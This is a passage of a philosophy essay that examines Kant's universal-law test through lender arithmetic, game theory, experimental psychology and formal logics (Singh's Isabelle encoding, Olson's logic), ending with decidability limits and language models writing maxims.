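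We can sometimes answer this question from the purpose, as when the fisherman only wants a good supper tonight, but most people who want more fish have no date in mind. Waiting for the effects to stabilize doesn't always help either, because new customers may keep arriving, as in Kaplan's example of the dishonest seller.

### Only what follows necessarily and at once

Kleingeld's rule would remove much of this guesswork. The person applying the test considers only what follows necessarily and immediately from the maxim's becoming a law. He builds the imagined world from the content of the maxim, adding only that people know the law. He doesn't use past experience to estimate what would probably happen over time. Kleingeld therefore rejects the explanation that the borrower's maxim fails because trust would decline and promising would gradually die out.

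The rule makes the test much easier to apply, since nobody has to guess what lenders or schools would do next year. It also weakens the test. The new hook would pass at this stage, because the collapse of the fish population depends on how fast fish breed, which isn't part of anyone's maxim. Korsgaard's argument about the exam would also fail, since the school needs time to notice that its new students are incompetent. Kleingeld could still look for a contradiction at the second stage, but there too she considers only what the idea of the imagined world contains.

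The false promise is supposed to be the easy case for this rule. Written out in full, the argument has six steps.

1. Everyone who believes himself in need of money borrows it on a false promise.
2. Everyone knows this.
3. The lender knows that this borrower believes himself in need.
4. So the lender knows that the promise is false and doesn't believe it.
5. The lender hands over money only if he believes he will get it back.
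6. So the borrower gets nothing.

The first two steps come from making the maxim a publicly known law, and the fourth follows from the first three. The fifth is an assumption about lenders, but a fairly harmless one, since anyone who recognizes that the promise is insincere and hands over the money anyway is giving a gift, as Ruth would be.

The third step is harder to justify. In her 2017 paper, Kleingeld describes the maxim as one for people who believe they are in need, but she says everyone in the universalised world knows that repayment promises by people "asking for loans" are false. The two groups are the same only if everyone who asks for a loan is in need. In 2023 she writes that lenders would not believe people in need of money, which leaves open how lenders would recognise them.

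Kleingeld's rule by itself condemns the false promise only if the maxim covers everyone who borrows. Kant's wording is loose enough to allow this, since one could say that anyone who asks for a loan is, by definition, in need of money. The request alone would then show the lender that the maxim applies to the borrower. But suppose a man's maxim is to make false promises only when he is behind with his rent. Other people borrow to open a shop or pay for a wedding, and they intend to repay. Whether a lender can tell him from the others depends on gossip, record-keeping and how well he dresses, none of which his maxim mentions.

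Korsgaard allows facts about society, so she can consider what a lender would do with a mixed group of customers. On her account, a practice can survive some violations of its rules but not universal violation. If everyone behind with their rent lies and no one else does, the violation isn't universal. Her condition for lenders to believe promises is that promises are "normally true", so she would have to say how often they must be true to meet it.

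### A lender's arithmetic

In an invented example, a lender advances £100 to each customer, who promises to pay back £110. Honest customers repay in full, and those who make false promises repay nothing. The lender knows what share of his customers are lying but may not know which ones. He lends only if he expects to get back an average of at least £100 per loan.

If *h* is the honest share of the lender's customers, he expects 110 × *h* from each loan, so he lends only if *h* is at least 100/110, or about 90.9%. For him, "normally true" means that no more than one in eleven promises is false.

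Now make the borrower's maxim a law, so that every customer in need lies and everyone else is honest.

| Customers in need | What the lender can see | Promised repayment | Expected repayment per loan | Does the false promise work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Nothing | £110 | £104.50 | Yes |
| 10% | Nothing | £110 | £99 | No |
| 10% | Nothing | £112 | £100.80 | Yes |
| 10% | Half of those in need | £110 | £104.21 from the customers he doesn't recognise | Only for those he doesn't recognise |
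| Any share | Everyone in need | £110 | £0 from those in need | No |

The first two rows differ only in how many people are short of money. So if lenders can't recognise people in need and don't change their terms, the maxim passes in a prosperous year and fails in a recession. That is an odd result for a perfect duty, since the lie and the lender's loss are the same in both cases.

In the third row, the lender adapts by asking for £2 more. Honest customers pay for the lies, and the false promise works again. But if half the customers were lying, he would have to ask for £200, and honest people would probably stop borrowing from him.

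The fourth row shows that lying doesn't always get harder when the lender knows more. If 10% of customers are in need and he can't recognise any of them, he lends to nobody. If he can recognise half of them, he turns those people away and lends to the remaining 95 customers in every 100, which is profitable because 90 of them are honest. The five liars in that group therefore get their money.

Only the last row gives the firm result Kant wanted, and it holds however few people are in need. This result requires the lender to know who is in need as well as what the law is. If the lender lacks that knowledge, the verdict depends on a threshold, and someone has to supply the numbers.

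### The formula as a game

Game theory is a natural way to write these choices down exactly, since it studies situations in which each person's result depends on what everyone does. Braham and van Hees (2012), in *Constructing the Formula of Universal Law*, use it to define both stages of Kant's test.

- A *game frame* is a set of possible worlds, each with its own game. The game specifies the players, the strategies open to each, their preferences, and a function π that gives the outcome of any combination of strategies. In each world *w*, some combinations are ones that the players can carry out together. Call this set D(*w*).
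- A *maxim* assigns two things to each world. One is an outcome-intention, A(*w*), which is the set of outcomes the person aims at. The other is an action-intention, which is the set of strategies that count as acting on the maxim.
- A *similarity relation* determines which maxims of different people match. It is needed because my maxim aims at a loan for me and yours aims at a loan for you. M(*w*) is the set of combinations in which everyone acts on the matching maxim.

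A maxim contains a contradiction in conception if, in some world *w*, D(*w*) and M(*w*) have no combination in common, so that people cannot all act on it together there. A maxim that passes this stage contains a contradiction in the will if, in some world *w*, every combination in both sets leads to an outcome outside A(*w*), so that the agent fails to get what he wants whenever everyone acts on the maxim there.

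A small game, also invented, illustrates the definitions. Anna and Ben each ask a moneylender for £100 and promise to pay back £220. The moneylender knows how many of them are lying but not which, so he lends to both or to neither. He lends if only one is lying, since he expects to get back an average of £110 per loan, but refuses if both are, since he expects to get nothing back.

| | Ben is honest | Ben lies |
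|---|---|---|
| **Anna is honest** | Both get loans | Both get loans |
| **Anna lies** | Both get loans | Neither gets a loan |

Anna's maxim is to lie when she is short of money, in order to get a loan. In a world where Anna and Ben are both short of money and act on matching maxims, both lie. Both can tell the lie, so the maxim passes the first stage, but Anna doesn't get her loan, so it fails the second. In another world, only Anna is short of money and Ben asks honestly, so her lie works. The maxim still fails the test, because failing in one world is enough to rule it out.

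This improves on the lender's arithmetic, since the duty not to lie no longer lapses when times are good. But it is hard to decide which worlds to include. If the moneylender has no money in one of them, even a sincere promise gets Anna nothing, and her honest maxim would fail too. Whoever applies the test has to exclude that world or let the maxim have a different aim in it.

The game also puts the false promise at the wrong stage. Kant treats it as a contradiction in conception, and Braham and van Hees list it as his example of one. The game gives that result only if a promise nobody believes isn't a promise, so that Anna and Ben cannot both make false promises. D(*w*) then excludes the combination in which both lie, and the maxim fails at the first stage. This is the logical reading. Whether Anna violates a perfect or an imperfect duty therefore depends on what D(*w*) contains. Braham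 and van Hees use the phrase "practical contradiction" for the second stage, whereas Korsgaard finds practical contradictions at both.

The word "every" in the second definition makes the test rather lenient. If everyone who wants a tennis court goes at about seven, our player comes first in some possible order of arrival, so his maxim passes, at least in a world like that one.

Braham and van Hees also prove three general results about which maxims pass:

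1. If the action guarantees the intended outcome whatever anyone else does, and everyone can act on the maxim together, it passes. They give the example of Henry Sidgwick's strong man, who does well enough without help.
2. A maxim passes if everyone who holds a matching one aims at the same outcomes and is willing to use any strategy that could lead to them. They name utilitarianism as an example.
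3. A maxim passes if it tells each person to play an equilibrium strategy and to aim at whatever outcomes equilibrium play produces. In an equilibrium, in the usual sense, nobody can do better by changing strategy alone. Their example is ethical egoism.

The second result holds because each person's maxim allows any strategy that could lead to the shared aim. If people can carry out some combination of strategies that achieves the aim, their maxims allow every strategy in it, so there is at least one way for everyone to act on the maxim and succeed. This reasoning doesn't require the aim to be good. Fanatics who all want to rid a country of some minority, and will use any means that could do it, pass the test for the same reason as utilitarians.

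Braham and van Hees note that their version of the second stage may be too weak, or that the awkward maxims may actually fail at the first stage. Another possible response is to accept that the test does less than Kant thought. Van Hees and Braham (2015) suggest "comprehensive Kantianism", which applies the formula to a person's whole system of maxims rather than to each maxim separately. The strong man might then fail the test if he also has a maxim of borrowing his neighbours' tools. The fanatics are less likely to fail, because their maxims may fit together very well.

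Some economists use a simpler idea, in which each player chooses the strategy he would like everyone to choose. In *Response to Braham and van Hees, Sher, Vallentyne, and Laslier*, Roemer (2020), who defends this approach, accepts their point that his theory selects actions in a game, whereas Kant's imperative concerns maxims. The difference matters for the practical reading because applying it requires knowing what each person was trying to achieve.

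The definitions do not predict what lenders would do. Whoever writes down the game must make that prediction first, because the function π already includes the moneylender's response. Likewise, when a computer program runs the test, people have already put the prediction into the background facts they give it. The definitions do make it much harder to overlook an assumption.

### What people mean by the question

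Korsgaard remarks that "what if everybody did that?" is a familiar way of testing whether a reason is sufficient. Levine and colleagues studied how people use the question, concentrating on *threshold problems*, in which an action harms nobody if a few people do it and harms everyone if many do. The fishing hook is an example. A false promise is not strictly a threshold problem, because even one costs a lender his money.

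In their first study, 150 people recruited online read twelve short stories about wrongdoing and judged which explanations of why the act was wrong were convincing. For threshold problems, 77% of responses accepted the explanation that the outcome would be bad if everyone did it, and only 20% accepted the explanation that the action had harmed someone. For stories about direct harm, such as hitting a person, 90% accepted the explanation from harm, though 52% accepted the one about everyone doing it.

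The next study tested whether people's judgments followed the same reasoning. In the fishing story, John wants to use the new hook and knows that nobody else will. In one version the others have no interest in it, while in the other they would all like to use it but don't because they worry about the fish. John's action has the same effects in both versions, but 76% of about 600 people found it acceptable in the first and 44% in the second.

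This might have been because people thought the others' restraint had established a rule. To rule this out, the researchers kept the restraint the same and varied how many hooks the lake could support. All the others wanted the hook but were personally committed to traditional fishing. When the lake could support any number of hooks, 93% found John's action acceptable. When more than five hooks would destroy the fish population, 51% did.

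Levine and colleagues also wrote the reasoning as a formula:

P(acceptable) = 1 / (1 + e^(τ(U(0) − U(*n*)) + β))

Here *n* is the number of interested parties, and U is how well things go when that many people act. The number τ measures how strongly the difference in outcomes affects the judgement, and β measures a general tendency to approve or disapprove. The formula predicts a sharp drop in approval when *n* passes the point where the fish population begins to suffer.

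To test this, they asked the same people about six values of *n* from 0 to 19. 55% approved of John's action every time, and 18% never did. The remaining 27% changed their answers, and their approval dropped mostly around the threshold, wherever the story had set it. So only about a quarter of participants clearly reasoned by asking what would happen if everyone felt free to act.

The effect was weaker among 191 children aged four to eleven, who heard about a boy who wanted to take a stone from a path for his collection. They were more likely to approve if no other child wanted one. But nearly four in five of those who heard both versions gave the same answer to each.

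The most important study for the practical reading separated self-defeat from collective harm. In the original story, if everyone uses the hook, John suffers along with everyone else. In the new version, he runs a tour boat and wants to use a new motor oil that will increase his profits. The fishermen could profit from it too, but if too many boats use it, the fish will die. John doesn't need fish, so his plan works just as well if everyone does the same, and his maxim passes Korsgaard's test.

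People's judgements didn't follow that test. When the fishermen had no interest in the oil, 71% found John's action acceptable, but when they all wanted to use it, only 42% did. The difference was much the same as in the original story.

A separate group of about 400 people confirmed that the stories worked as intended. Of those who read about the tour boat, 90% thought John would be at least as likely to achieve his goal if everyone used the oil, compared with 96% if only he did. But only 14% thought the fishermen would be no worse off if everyone used it, compared with 87% if only John did. The difference in John's prospects was too small to explain the drop in approval.

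In this study, people's judgements followed collective harm, which weakens Korsgaard's appeal to the familiar question of what would happen if everyone did it. When people ask this about using the oil, they are thinking about the fishermen, whose losses count on the practical reading only if they spoil John's plan. The finding doesn't refute Korsgaard, because she was asking what makes a reason sufficient, and most people may simply not reason as Kant thought they should. The story also didn't involve a lie, and in a case that did, people might care more that the agent relies on others' honesty.

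## Writing the test as a formal system

Before a computer can apply the practical test, someone has to write it in a formal language with exact rules for what follows from what. The philosopher Moshe Kroy made a partial attempt in 1976. Kroy's version of the Formula of Universal Law says that if an act is permissible for one person, it is permissible for everyone (Singh 2022, *Automated Kantian Ethics*). Because it evaluates acts rather than maxims, it doesn't include a purpose that universal adoption could defeat. Olson considers it a version of the Golden Rule (2026, *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*).

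In *Prospects for a Kantian Machine* (2006), T. M. Powers suggested formalizing the first formula of the categorical imperative with deontic logic, which has symbols for obligation and permission; non-monotonic logic, in which new information can cancel an earlier conclusion; or belief revision. In *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative* (2018), Lindner and Bentzen wrote a program for the Formula of Humanity. They noted that Powers had given no details, and that formalizing the first formula was in effect still an open problem.

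### Singh's definitions

Singh formalized the practical reading in Isabelle, a proof assistant. The user supplies definitions and proofs, and Isabelle checks every step. Singh added about 100 lines to an existing version of a deontic logic by José Carmo and Andrew Jones, in which a person can be obliged to do one thing in the context of another.

Her main definitions are these:

- A *maxim* is a triple (C, A, G): in circumstances C, do act A for goal G.
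- A person *wills* the maxim if, whenever C holds, that person does A.
- The maxim is *effective* for a person if G comes about exactly when that person wills it.
- It is *not universalisable* if, when everyone wills it, it is not effective.
- It is *well-formed* if C implies neither A nor G.

Her version of Kant's formula says that a well-formed maxim is prohibited if it is not universalisable. She limited the formula to well-formed maxims because it turned out to be inconsistent without that limit, which is meant to exclude maxims such as "When I eat breakfast, I will eat breakfast to eat breakfast".

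Singh used the system on three cases. She defined a lie as a knowing falsehood told for a goal that requires someone to believe it, and assumed that if everyone utters a given falsehood, nobody believes it. Isabelle then proved that lying is prohibited. A joke may also be a falsehood, but it is told for a goal that doesn't require anyone to believe it, and Isabelle proved that joking is permissible.

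For the case of the murderer at the door, she assumed that he searches elsewhere if he believes the lie, and that nobody believes a statement they think is a lie. She also assumed that once a maxim is universal, people expect others to act on it whenever those others *believe* they are in its circumstances. This last assumption follows Korsgaard rather than Pruss on whether the maxim should mention a belief or a fact. From these assumptions, she used Isabelle to prove that the lie is permissible.

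She also designed eight tests of whether a formalisation is faithful to Kant. For example, obligations should never contradict each other, and the system should be able to prohibit natural acts as well as conventional ones. The deontic logic without any version of Kant's formula passed none, Kroy's version passed two, and hers passed all eight.

### A world with one borrower

Under her definition of a well-formed maxim, the formula applies only if C is true at every world and A and G are false at every world, a consequence she does not discuss. In logic, "C implies G" is false at a world only if C is true and G is false there, and the formula applies only to maxims that are well-formed at every world.

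The table works this out for a model with a single world. It compares Daniel's false promise with a harmless maxim.

| | False promise to get a loan | Giving a hungry neighbour bread so that she is fed |
|---|---|---|
| Circumstances (C) | True: he is short of money | True: she is hungry |
| Act (A) | False: he makes no false promise | False: he gives her no bread |
| Goal (G) | False: he gets no loan | False: she is not fed |
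| He wills the maxim (if C, then A) | False | False |
| Everyone wills it | False | False |
| If everyone wills it, it is not effective | True, because nobody wills it | True, because nobody wills it |
| Verdict | Prohibited | Prohibited |

An "if" statement counts as true when its first part is false. The agent never wills a well-formed maxim, so "everyone wills it" is always false and the maxim always counts as not universalisable. The formula therefore prohibits every well-formed maxim.

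Singh's output fits this result. The proof that lying is prohibited assumes that the maxim is well-formed and that its circumstances hold, but it never uses the definition of a lie or the assumption about trust, so the same proof would work for giving bread. When she used Nitpick, a program that looks for small counterexamples, to check whether the formula already held in the plain logic, it returned a counterexample with one world and one person, where C is true and A and G are false.

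The two permissions are harder to explain, because Singh assumes that those maxims are well-formed too. If "permissible" means "not prohibited", her assumptions contradict the formula, and anything follows from a contradiction. According to a comment in the proof about the murderer, the proof's common-sense assumptions are unused because they are too weak to produce a prohibition. Her eight tests could not have revealed the problem, since none requires the system to permit anything.

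The definition can be repaired by requiring only that C holds without A at *some* world, and without G at some world. If willing and effectiveness are then judged world by world, a maxim fails when its goal is not achieved in any world where everyone acts on the maxim. Giving bread passes, because the neighbour is fed in at least one such world. Lying fails only if the assumption about trust is true, which is what Singh intended.

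Isabelle worked correctly here. Diekmann's *Einführung in Mathematische Modellierung mit Isabelle/HOL am Beispiel Philosophie* (2023) explains that the correctness of Isabelle's proofs depends on a core of only about 2,500 lines of code. But Isabelle checks only whether a conclusion follows from the definitions, not whether the definitions mean what their author intended.

### Olson's logic

Olson's logic, published in April 2026, also follows the practical reading, but Olson tries to derive the contradiction from rules about willing and causing. The logic has four main expressions. *Does(a, b)* means that person *a* does action *b*. *Wills(a, φ)* means that *a* wills that φ be true. *Causes(φ, ψ)* means that φ, an act or omission, brings about ψ. *For(φ, ψ)* stands for the maxim "I will do φ to achieve ψ".

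In the rules below, → means "if … then", ¬ means "not", and ⊢ means that the right side follows from the left.

| Rule | Statement | In words |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | Causes(φ, ψ) ⊢ φ → ψ | If an action causes a result and the person acts, the result occurs |
| R2 | Wills(a, φ) ⊢ ¬Wills(a, ¬φ) | Nobody wills both a thing and its opposite |
| R3 | φ → ψ ⊢ Wills(a, φ) → Wills(a, ψ) | Whoever wills a thing wills what it implies |
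| R4′ | ⊢ Wills(a, φ) → Alive(a) | Only the living will anything |
| R5 | For(φ, ψ) ⊢ φ ∧ Wills(a, ψ) | Whoever acts on a maxim does the action and wills the purpose |
| R6 | For(φ, ψ) ⊢ Causes(φ, ψ) | Whoever acts on a maxim does something that causes the purpose |

R4′ is an instance of a general rule, R4, which says that willing has necessary conditions. Olson gives only this instance and does not give a full list of the conditions.

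Universalising is a mechanical step. Olson's example is Karli, who wants to make her friend Jan a false promise of repayment to get money for travelling:

For(Does(karli, falsePromise(jan)), HasTravelMoney(karli))

The transformation replaces each name with a variable. The agent, and anyone or anything named in the purpose, becomes "every". Whatever is named only in the action becomes "some". The result is

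∀x (Wills(x, HasTravelMoney(x)) → ∃y Does(x, falsePromise(y))),

or "everyone who wills to have travel money makes someone a false promise". Olson leaves circumstances out of the maxim to prevent tailoring, but concedes that the description still matters. If Karli's murder of Jan is described as destroying a collection of cells, it might pass.

Let Γ stand for the background facts and UL(M) for the universalised form of the maxim M. The maxim is permissible exactly when no contradiction follows from Γ and the agent's willing both M and UL(M). By default, a maxim that cannot be proved permissible is impermissible.

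### The three proofs

The case against the false promise uses three background facts. Someone other than Karli wants travel money (B1). A promise to repay gets a person the money only if the lender believes it (B2). People believe such promises only if nobody makes false ones (B3).

1. Karli wills the universal law.
2. By B1, that law has at least one person making a false promise. By R3, Karli wills this too.
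3. By B3, she therefore wills that nobody believes promises to repay.
4. By B2, she wills that her own false promise does not get her the money.
5. She also wills her maxim. By R6 and R3, she wills that her false promise does get her the money.
6. R2 forbids willing both, so the maxim is impermissible.

In the murder case, Karli kills Jan, a rival candidate, to be hired over her and hold the job securely. Olson assumes that killing a rival achieves this only if nobody kills the killer, and that someone else wants to be hired over Karli. Because Karli's purpose names Jan, the universal law covers everyone who wants to be hired over someone else, not only the runner-up. Somebody therefore murders Karli, and her plan fails.

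This settles which rule to universalise, which Korsgaard's example left open. It also puts security into the maxim itself, so Olson doesn't need her claim that wanting a job includes wanting to keep it. But the proof still works if we replace "murder" with "outperform" throughout. Being outperformed also makes an employee's job insecure, so the same logic would rule out honest competition for secure jobs.

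Karli's maxim, which is to have leisure by never helping anyone, fails in a different way. Olson assumes that everyone wants leisure and that nobody can live without some help from another person. When Karli wills the universal law, she wills that nobody help her, and therefore that she not be alive. But by R4′ willing anything requires being alive, so by R3 she also wills that she be alive.

Being alive therefore plays the role of Korsgaard's essential purposes. It is a much more modest purpose than general effectiveness and harder to dispute, but it also supports a more modest duty. If Karli adopted the maxim of giving only the help that keeps people alive and otherwise enjoying her leisure, she would survive in the universalised world, so her maxim would pass this test.

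### Condemned before anyone else lies

The proof about the false promise reaches its contradiction even without the universal law. By R5, Karli's maxim includes her making a false promise, so somebody makes one. It follows by B3 that nobody believes promises to repay, and by B2 that her promise gets her nothing. But by R6 it gets her the money.

These premises imply that no liar can succeed, even in the actual world. Yet Kant's borrower gets his loan because most people keep their word. Korsgaard insisted that his conduct was coherent, but Olson's version makes it incoherent from the start.

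Under these premises, honest borrowing also fails the test. If the background facts include one false promise, such as the one Daniel made to Ruth, then by B3 nobody believes any promise to repay, so Karli's maxim of borrowing money and paying it back is contradictory.

Olson knows that "all" and "some" are too crude here. Following Powers, who pointed out that promising survives occasional violations, Olson plans to add expressions for "few" and "most". Olson could then rewrite B3 so that people believe promises if most of them are true. But the proof would need more than one other person who wants money, and someone would have to supply a threshold.

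A simpler repair would keep "all" and change B3 so that people believe promises to repay only if *not everyone* who wants money makes false ones. The contradiction would then depend on the universal law, as it should. The murder proof already depends on the law, because without it Karli's rivals want her job but don't kill her for it.

### Willing what is not yet so

R3 raises a more general problem. In modal logic, which includes deontic logic, a rule like R3 normally applies only when φ → ψ is a logical truth, but Olson's proofs apply it to ordinary facts, such as the fact that someone else wants travel money.

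Suppose Γ also includes the fact that Karli has no travel money, which is why she is asking for some. Let P be the statement that Karli has travel money. An "if" statement counts as true whenever its second part is true, so "if P, then not-P" is true in Γ. By R3, if Karli wills P, she wills not-P. By R2, she cannot will both, so she cannot will to have travel money.

The argument applies whatever she wants and however she means to get it. By R5, R6 and R1, any maxim implies that its purpose comes about, so a maxim is impermissible if the facts include that its purpose has not come about. Olson's own example of a permissible maxim, that of a surgeon who cuts into a willing patient to save the patient's life, is therefore impermissible too if the facts include that the patient is not yet saved.

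Restricting R3 to logical truths would remove this result, but it would also block all three proofs, because none of their background facts is a logical truth. R3 could instead apply to facts that hold in the universalised world, such as what lenders need to believe, but not to facts about what is still to be achieved. That seems workable, but the logic has no rule for separating the two kinds of fact, so someone would have to do it case by case.

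Under R3, a person also wills everything her action implies, whether or not she wants it. Kleingeld limited her similar premise to necessary and immediate results, but Olson's rule has no such limit.

### Helping others for the sake of leisure

From the failure of Karli's maxim of never helping anyone, Olson derives a positive duty, glossed as "karli must help some agent(s)". The formal result contains more than that:

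Obl(For(∃x Does(karli, help(x)), LeisureTime(karli)))

In this logic, doing something for a purpose is obligatory when omitting it for that purpose is impermissible. Since Karli may not refuse to help someone in order to have leisure, Karli is obliged to help someone *in order to have leisure*. Kant's duty, however, was to help people who need help, and leisure is the selfish purpose that tempted Karli to refuse.

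The problem is worse if the facts include the statement that helping people does not bring Karli leisure. Acting on the new maxim would imply, by R6, that it does. The maxim is therefore contradictory, so the logic both requires and forbids it. In many deontic logics, whatever is obligatory is also permitted, but Olson's rules don't include this principle.

R4′ causes trouble with maxims whose action kills the agent. Suppose a soldier throws herself on a grenade to save her comrades. Her action implies that she is dead, but her willing it implies that she is alive. The logic cannot express that she was alive when she willed it and dead afterwards, so the two claims contradict each other and her act counts as wrong. Adding times to the logic would solve this.

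Olson also claims to separate perfect from imperfect duties. A contradiction in conception occurs when the agent wills both that her action causes her purpose and that it does not. A contradiction in the will occurs when she wills both a necessary condition of willing, such as being alive, and its opposite. These definitions match the practical reading well, but as written they require only that such a pair follow from the premises. In ordinary logic everything follows from a contradiction, so every maxim that fails meets both definitions. A program could avoid this by leaving out R2 while it searches for the pairs, since without R2 a conflict between two volitions is not yet a logical contradiction.

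Each of these faults can be at least partly repaired, so none of them shows that the practical test cannot be formalised. They could be found by ordinary checking only because Olson wrote out the rules and the proofs.

### What no program can settle

Even if Olson's logic were faultless, no algorithm could decide, for every sentence in it, whether that sentence is a logical truth. Olson's logic contains first-order logic, the logic of "all" and "some" applied to individuals, and in 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently proved that no such algorithm exists for first-order logic.

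In Olson's logic, a maxim's purpose can be any first-order sentence, and a maxim whose purpose is self-contradictory fails the test. A program that gave a correct verdict on every maxim would therefore also decide which first-order sentences are contradictory, which no program can do. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023) points out more generally that if no algorithm can solve a specific moral problem as a theory frames it, no algorithm can apply the theory in general.

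A program that searches for contradictions can confirm that a maxim is impermissible but not, in general, that it is permissible. A proof is a finite list of steps, so the program can go through all possible proofs in order of length. If a contradiction follows from the premises, the search will eventually find it. A maxim is permissible when no contradiction follows, and in that case the search may never end.

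In practice, a user has to stop the search at some point. Olson's default rule treats a maxim as impermissible if it can't be proved permissible, so a user who applied it when time ran out would be forbidding an action because the search was too slow. A user who instead allowed an action because no contradiction had been found yet would risk allowing one that a longer search would have shown to be impermissible.

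Many particular maxims cause no such difficulty. The contradictions in Olson's examples can be derived in only a few steps, and describing one model in which a set of premises are all true is enough to show that they are consistent. Singh did this with Nitpick, which found a model containing one world and two people.

### Finite worlds

There are only finitely many people, and whether this removes the limit depends on whether their number is fixed.

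Suppose everyone gets rid of a debt by passing it on to one other person. Nobody receives debts from two people, and the person who started the scheme receives none. This works in an endless line of people, because each person passes the debt to the next, but it is impossible in a group of *n* people, because *n* debts have to go to *n* − 1 people.

A program searching for a contradiction in this description would run forever, since the endless line satisfies it, and so would a program searching for a finite group that satisfies it, since none exists. But if the number of people is fixed at exactly 50, a program can prove that the scheme is impossible.

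If the group must be finite but may be of any size, the difficulty is reversed, and a program cannot always confirm that a maxim fails. It can try groups of one, two, three and so on, and will eventually find a consistent world if there is one. But Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no algorithm can decide in every case whether a finite model exists.

With a fixed number of people and a fixed list of facts about them, either verdict can be reached, at least in principle. Diekmann's different version of Kant's imperative, written in Isabelle, shows how. An action passes if its result is acceptable from everyone's point of view, whoever performs it. By Diekmann's own account, this version contradicts Kant in some respects, because it judges outcomes and treats the imperative as a generalisation of the Golden Rule.

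The example population is Alice, Bob, Carol and Eve. Because the people can be listed, the definition can be written as a program that checks all sixteen pairs of agent and affected person. The standard of acceptability is that nobody should lose property, and the action sets the agent's holdings to 3. The action passes if everyone starts with 0, but fails if Bob starts with 4, because his own action would leave him with 3. The program then lists Bob as both the culprit and the victim.

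Diekmann bars names from maxims by requiring that an action give the same result if two people trade places in the world, one acts instead of the other, and they trade back. This excludes "if I am Alice, do one thing, otherwise do another". An agent can still pick people out by their properties, for example by taking the possessions of anyone richer, so the requirement would not exclude Daniel's seventeen coins.

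The number of cases is finite, but it grows very quickly with the number of people. Suppose the only open question is who has made a false promise to whom. Among five people there are 20 possible promises, which gives 2²⁰, or about a million, combinations. With ten people there are 90 possible promises and about 1.2 × 10²⁷ combinations. Good software can avoid checking most of these one by one, but computer scientists generally expect that no method can keep the work from growing this way on every problem.

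*On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* estimates how much computation two versions of the Golden Rule require. If an agent consults only her own preferences, the work grows with the number of actions times the number of preferences. If she consults everyone else's, it is also multiplied by the number of other people. For two actions, five preferences and eight billion people, that is 80 billion steps, which a computer can handle easily, but knowing what eight billion people prefer is harder.

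The paper gives no such estimate for the categorical imperative. An analysis would need a computational description of a competent adult, and it would depend on what each agent expects of others. The practical test takes a lot of computation when the description of the universalised world leaves many facts open. If the description is complete, checking whether the agent gets what she wanted takes almost no time.

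### Language models as writers of maxims

Singh left for future work an "input parser" that would turn a real situation into a maxim. Her example was a military drone that has to decide whether to bomb a weapons factory next to a hospital. The parser might produce the maxim of bombing such a factory in wartime to shorten the war. She suggested that machine learning might help.

Language models can now write such formal statements. *DeonticBench* (2026) describes a common approach: a model translates rules into a programming language such as Prolog, and a separate program works out what follows from them. A statute's rules have already been written down by a legislature, but to formalize a maxim the model has to state someone's purpose, and to supply the background facts it has to state what people in an imaginary world would do.

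Farjami, Redondi and Valentino (2026) come closer to this in *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI*. They used Isabelle and included the Carmo–Jones logic that Singh had used, but they did not test Kant's formula. Each of their 103 cases has a premise, a conclusion and an explanation meant to connect them. In one, a patient confused by a high fever refuses a simple life-saving treatment. The conclusion is that you ought to treat him, and the explanation is that his refusal doesn't express an autonomous decision.

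The process has four stages:

1. A language model translates the case into formal logic.
2. The system checks that the formulas are grammatical and the premises consistent, since anything follows from inconsistent ones.
3. Isabelle tries to prove the conclusion.
4. If the proof fails, the model learns which step failed and rewrites the explanation, up to three times.

The researchers compared four logics and two models, GPT-4o and one from DeepSeek. The best combination was GPT-4o with a simple deontic logic in which obligation implies permission. It produced an explanation that Isabelle accepted in 80 of the 103 cases (77.67%). The Carmo–Jones logic can express more, including what a person ought to do after breaking another obligation, but the models made more grammatical mistakes with it.

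GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models would probably write better formulas. But the success rate measures only whether a model can produce premises from which the conclusion follows, not whether those premises are true. In the fourth stage, the conclusion and the missing link are already known, so the model can add whatever premise fills the gap. Olson's B3 is such a premise. It sounds like common sense and makes the proof work.

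The premises may also depend on how the question is worded. *Incoherent by Design* (2026) looks for conflicts between models' answers to differently worded prompts by translating the answers into modal logic. In a scenario about an elderly mother with late-stage dementia, one prompt stresses the universal rule of truthfulness and another stresses the duty to protect a vulnerable person. If a model wrote the maxim in such a case, the prompt's wording could determine whether the maxim's purpose was to deceive the mother or to spare her distress.

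A maxim is supposed to be the principle someone really acts on, and a model that writes one for a person can only infer it from what that person says or does. Sanwoolu (2025), in *Kantian deontology for AI*, argues that AI systems can be aligned within a Kantian framework without being moral agents. Even if so, the practical test would still need an accurate statement of a purpose, whoever holds it.

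A consistency check like that of Farjami and colleagues would not have caught the mistakes in the two Kantian systems, because Olson's three facts about promising are consistent with one another, and so are Singh's assumptions about lying. Three other checks would have caught them, and a computer could run all three. One is to remove the universal law and see whether the maxim still fails, as Karli's false promise does. Another is to replace the maxim with a harmless one, such as giving bread to a hungry neighbour, and see whether it passes. The last is to add an ordinary fact, such as that somebody once broke a promise or that the agent doesn't yet have what she wants, and see whether honest borrowing is still allowed.
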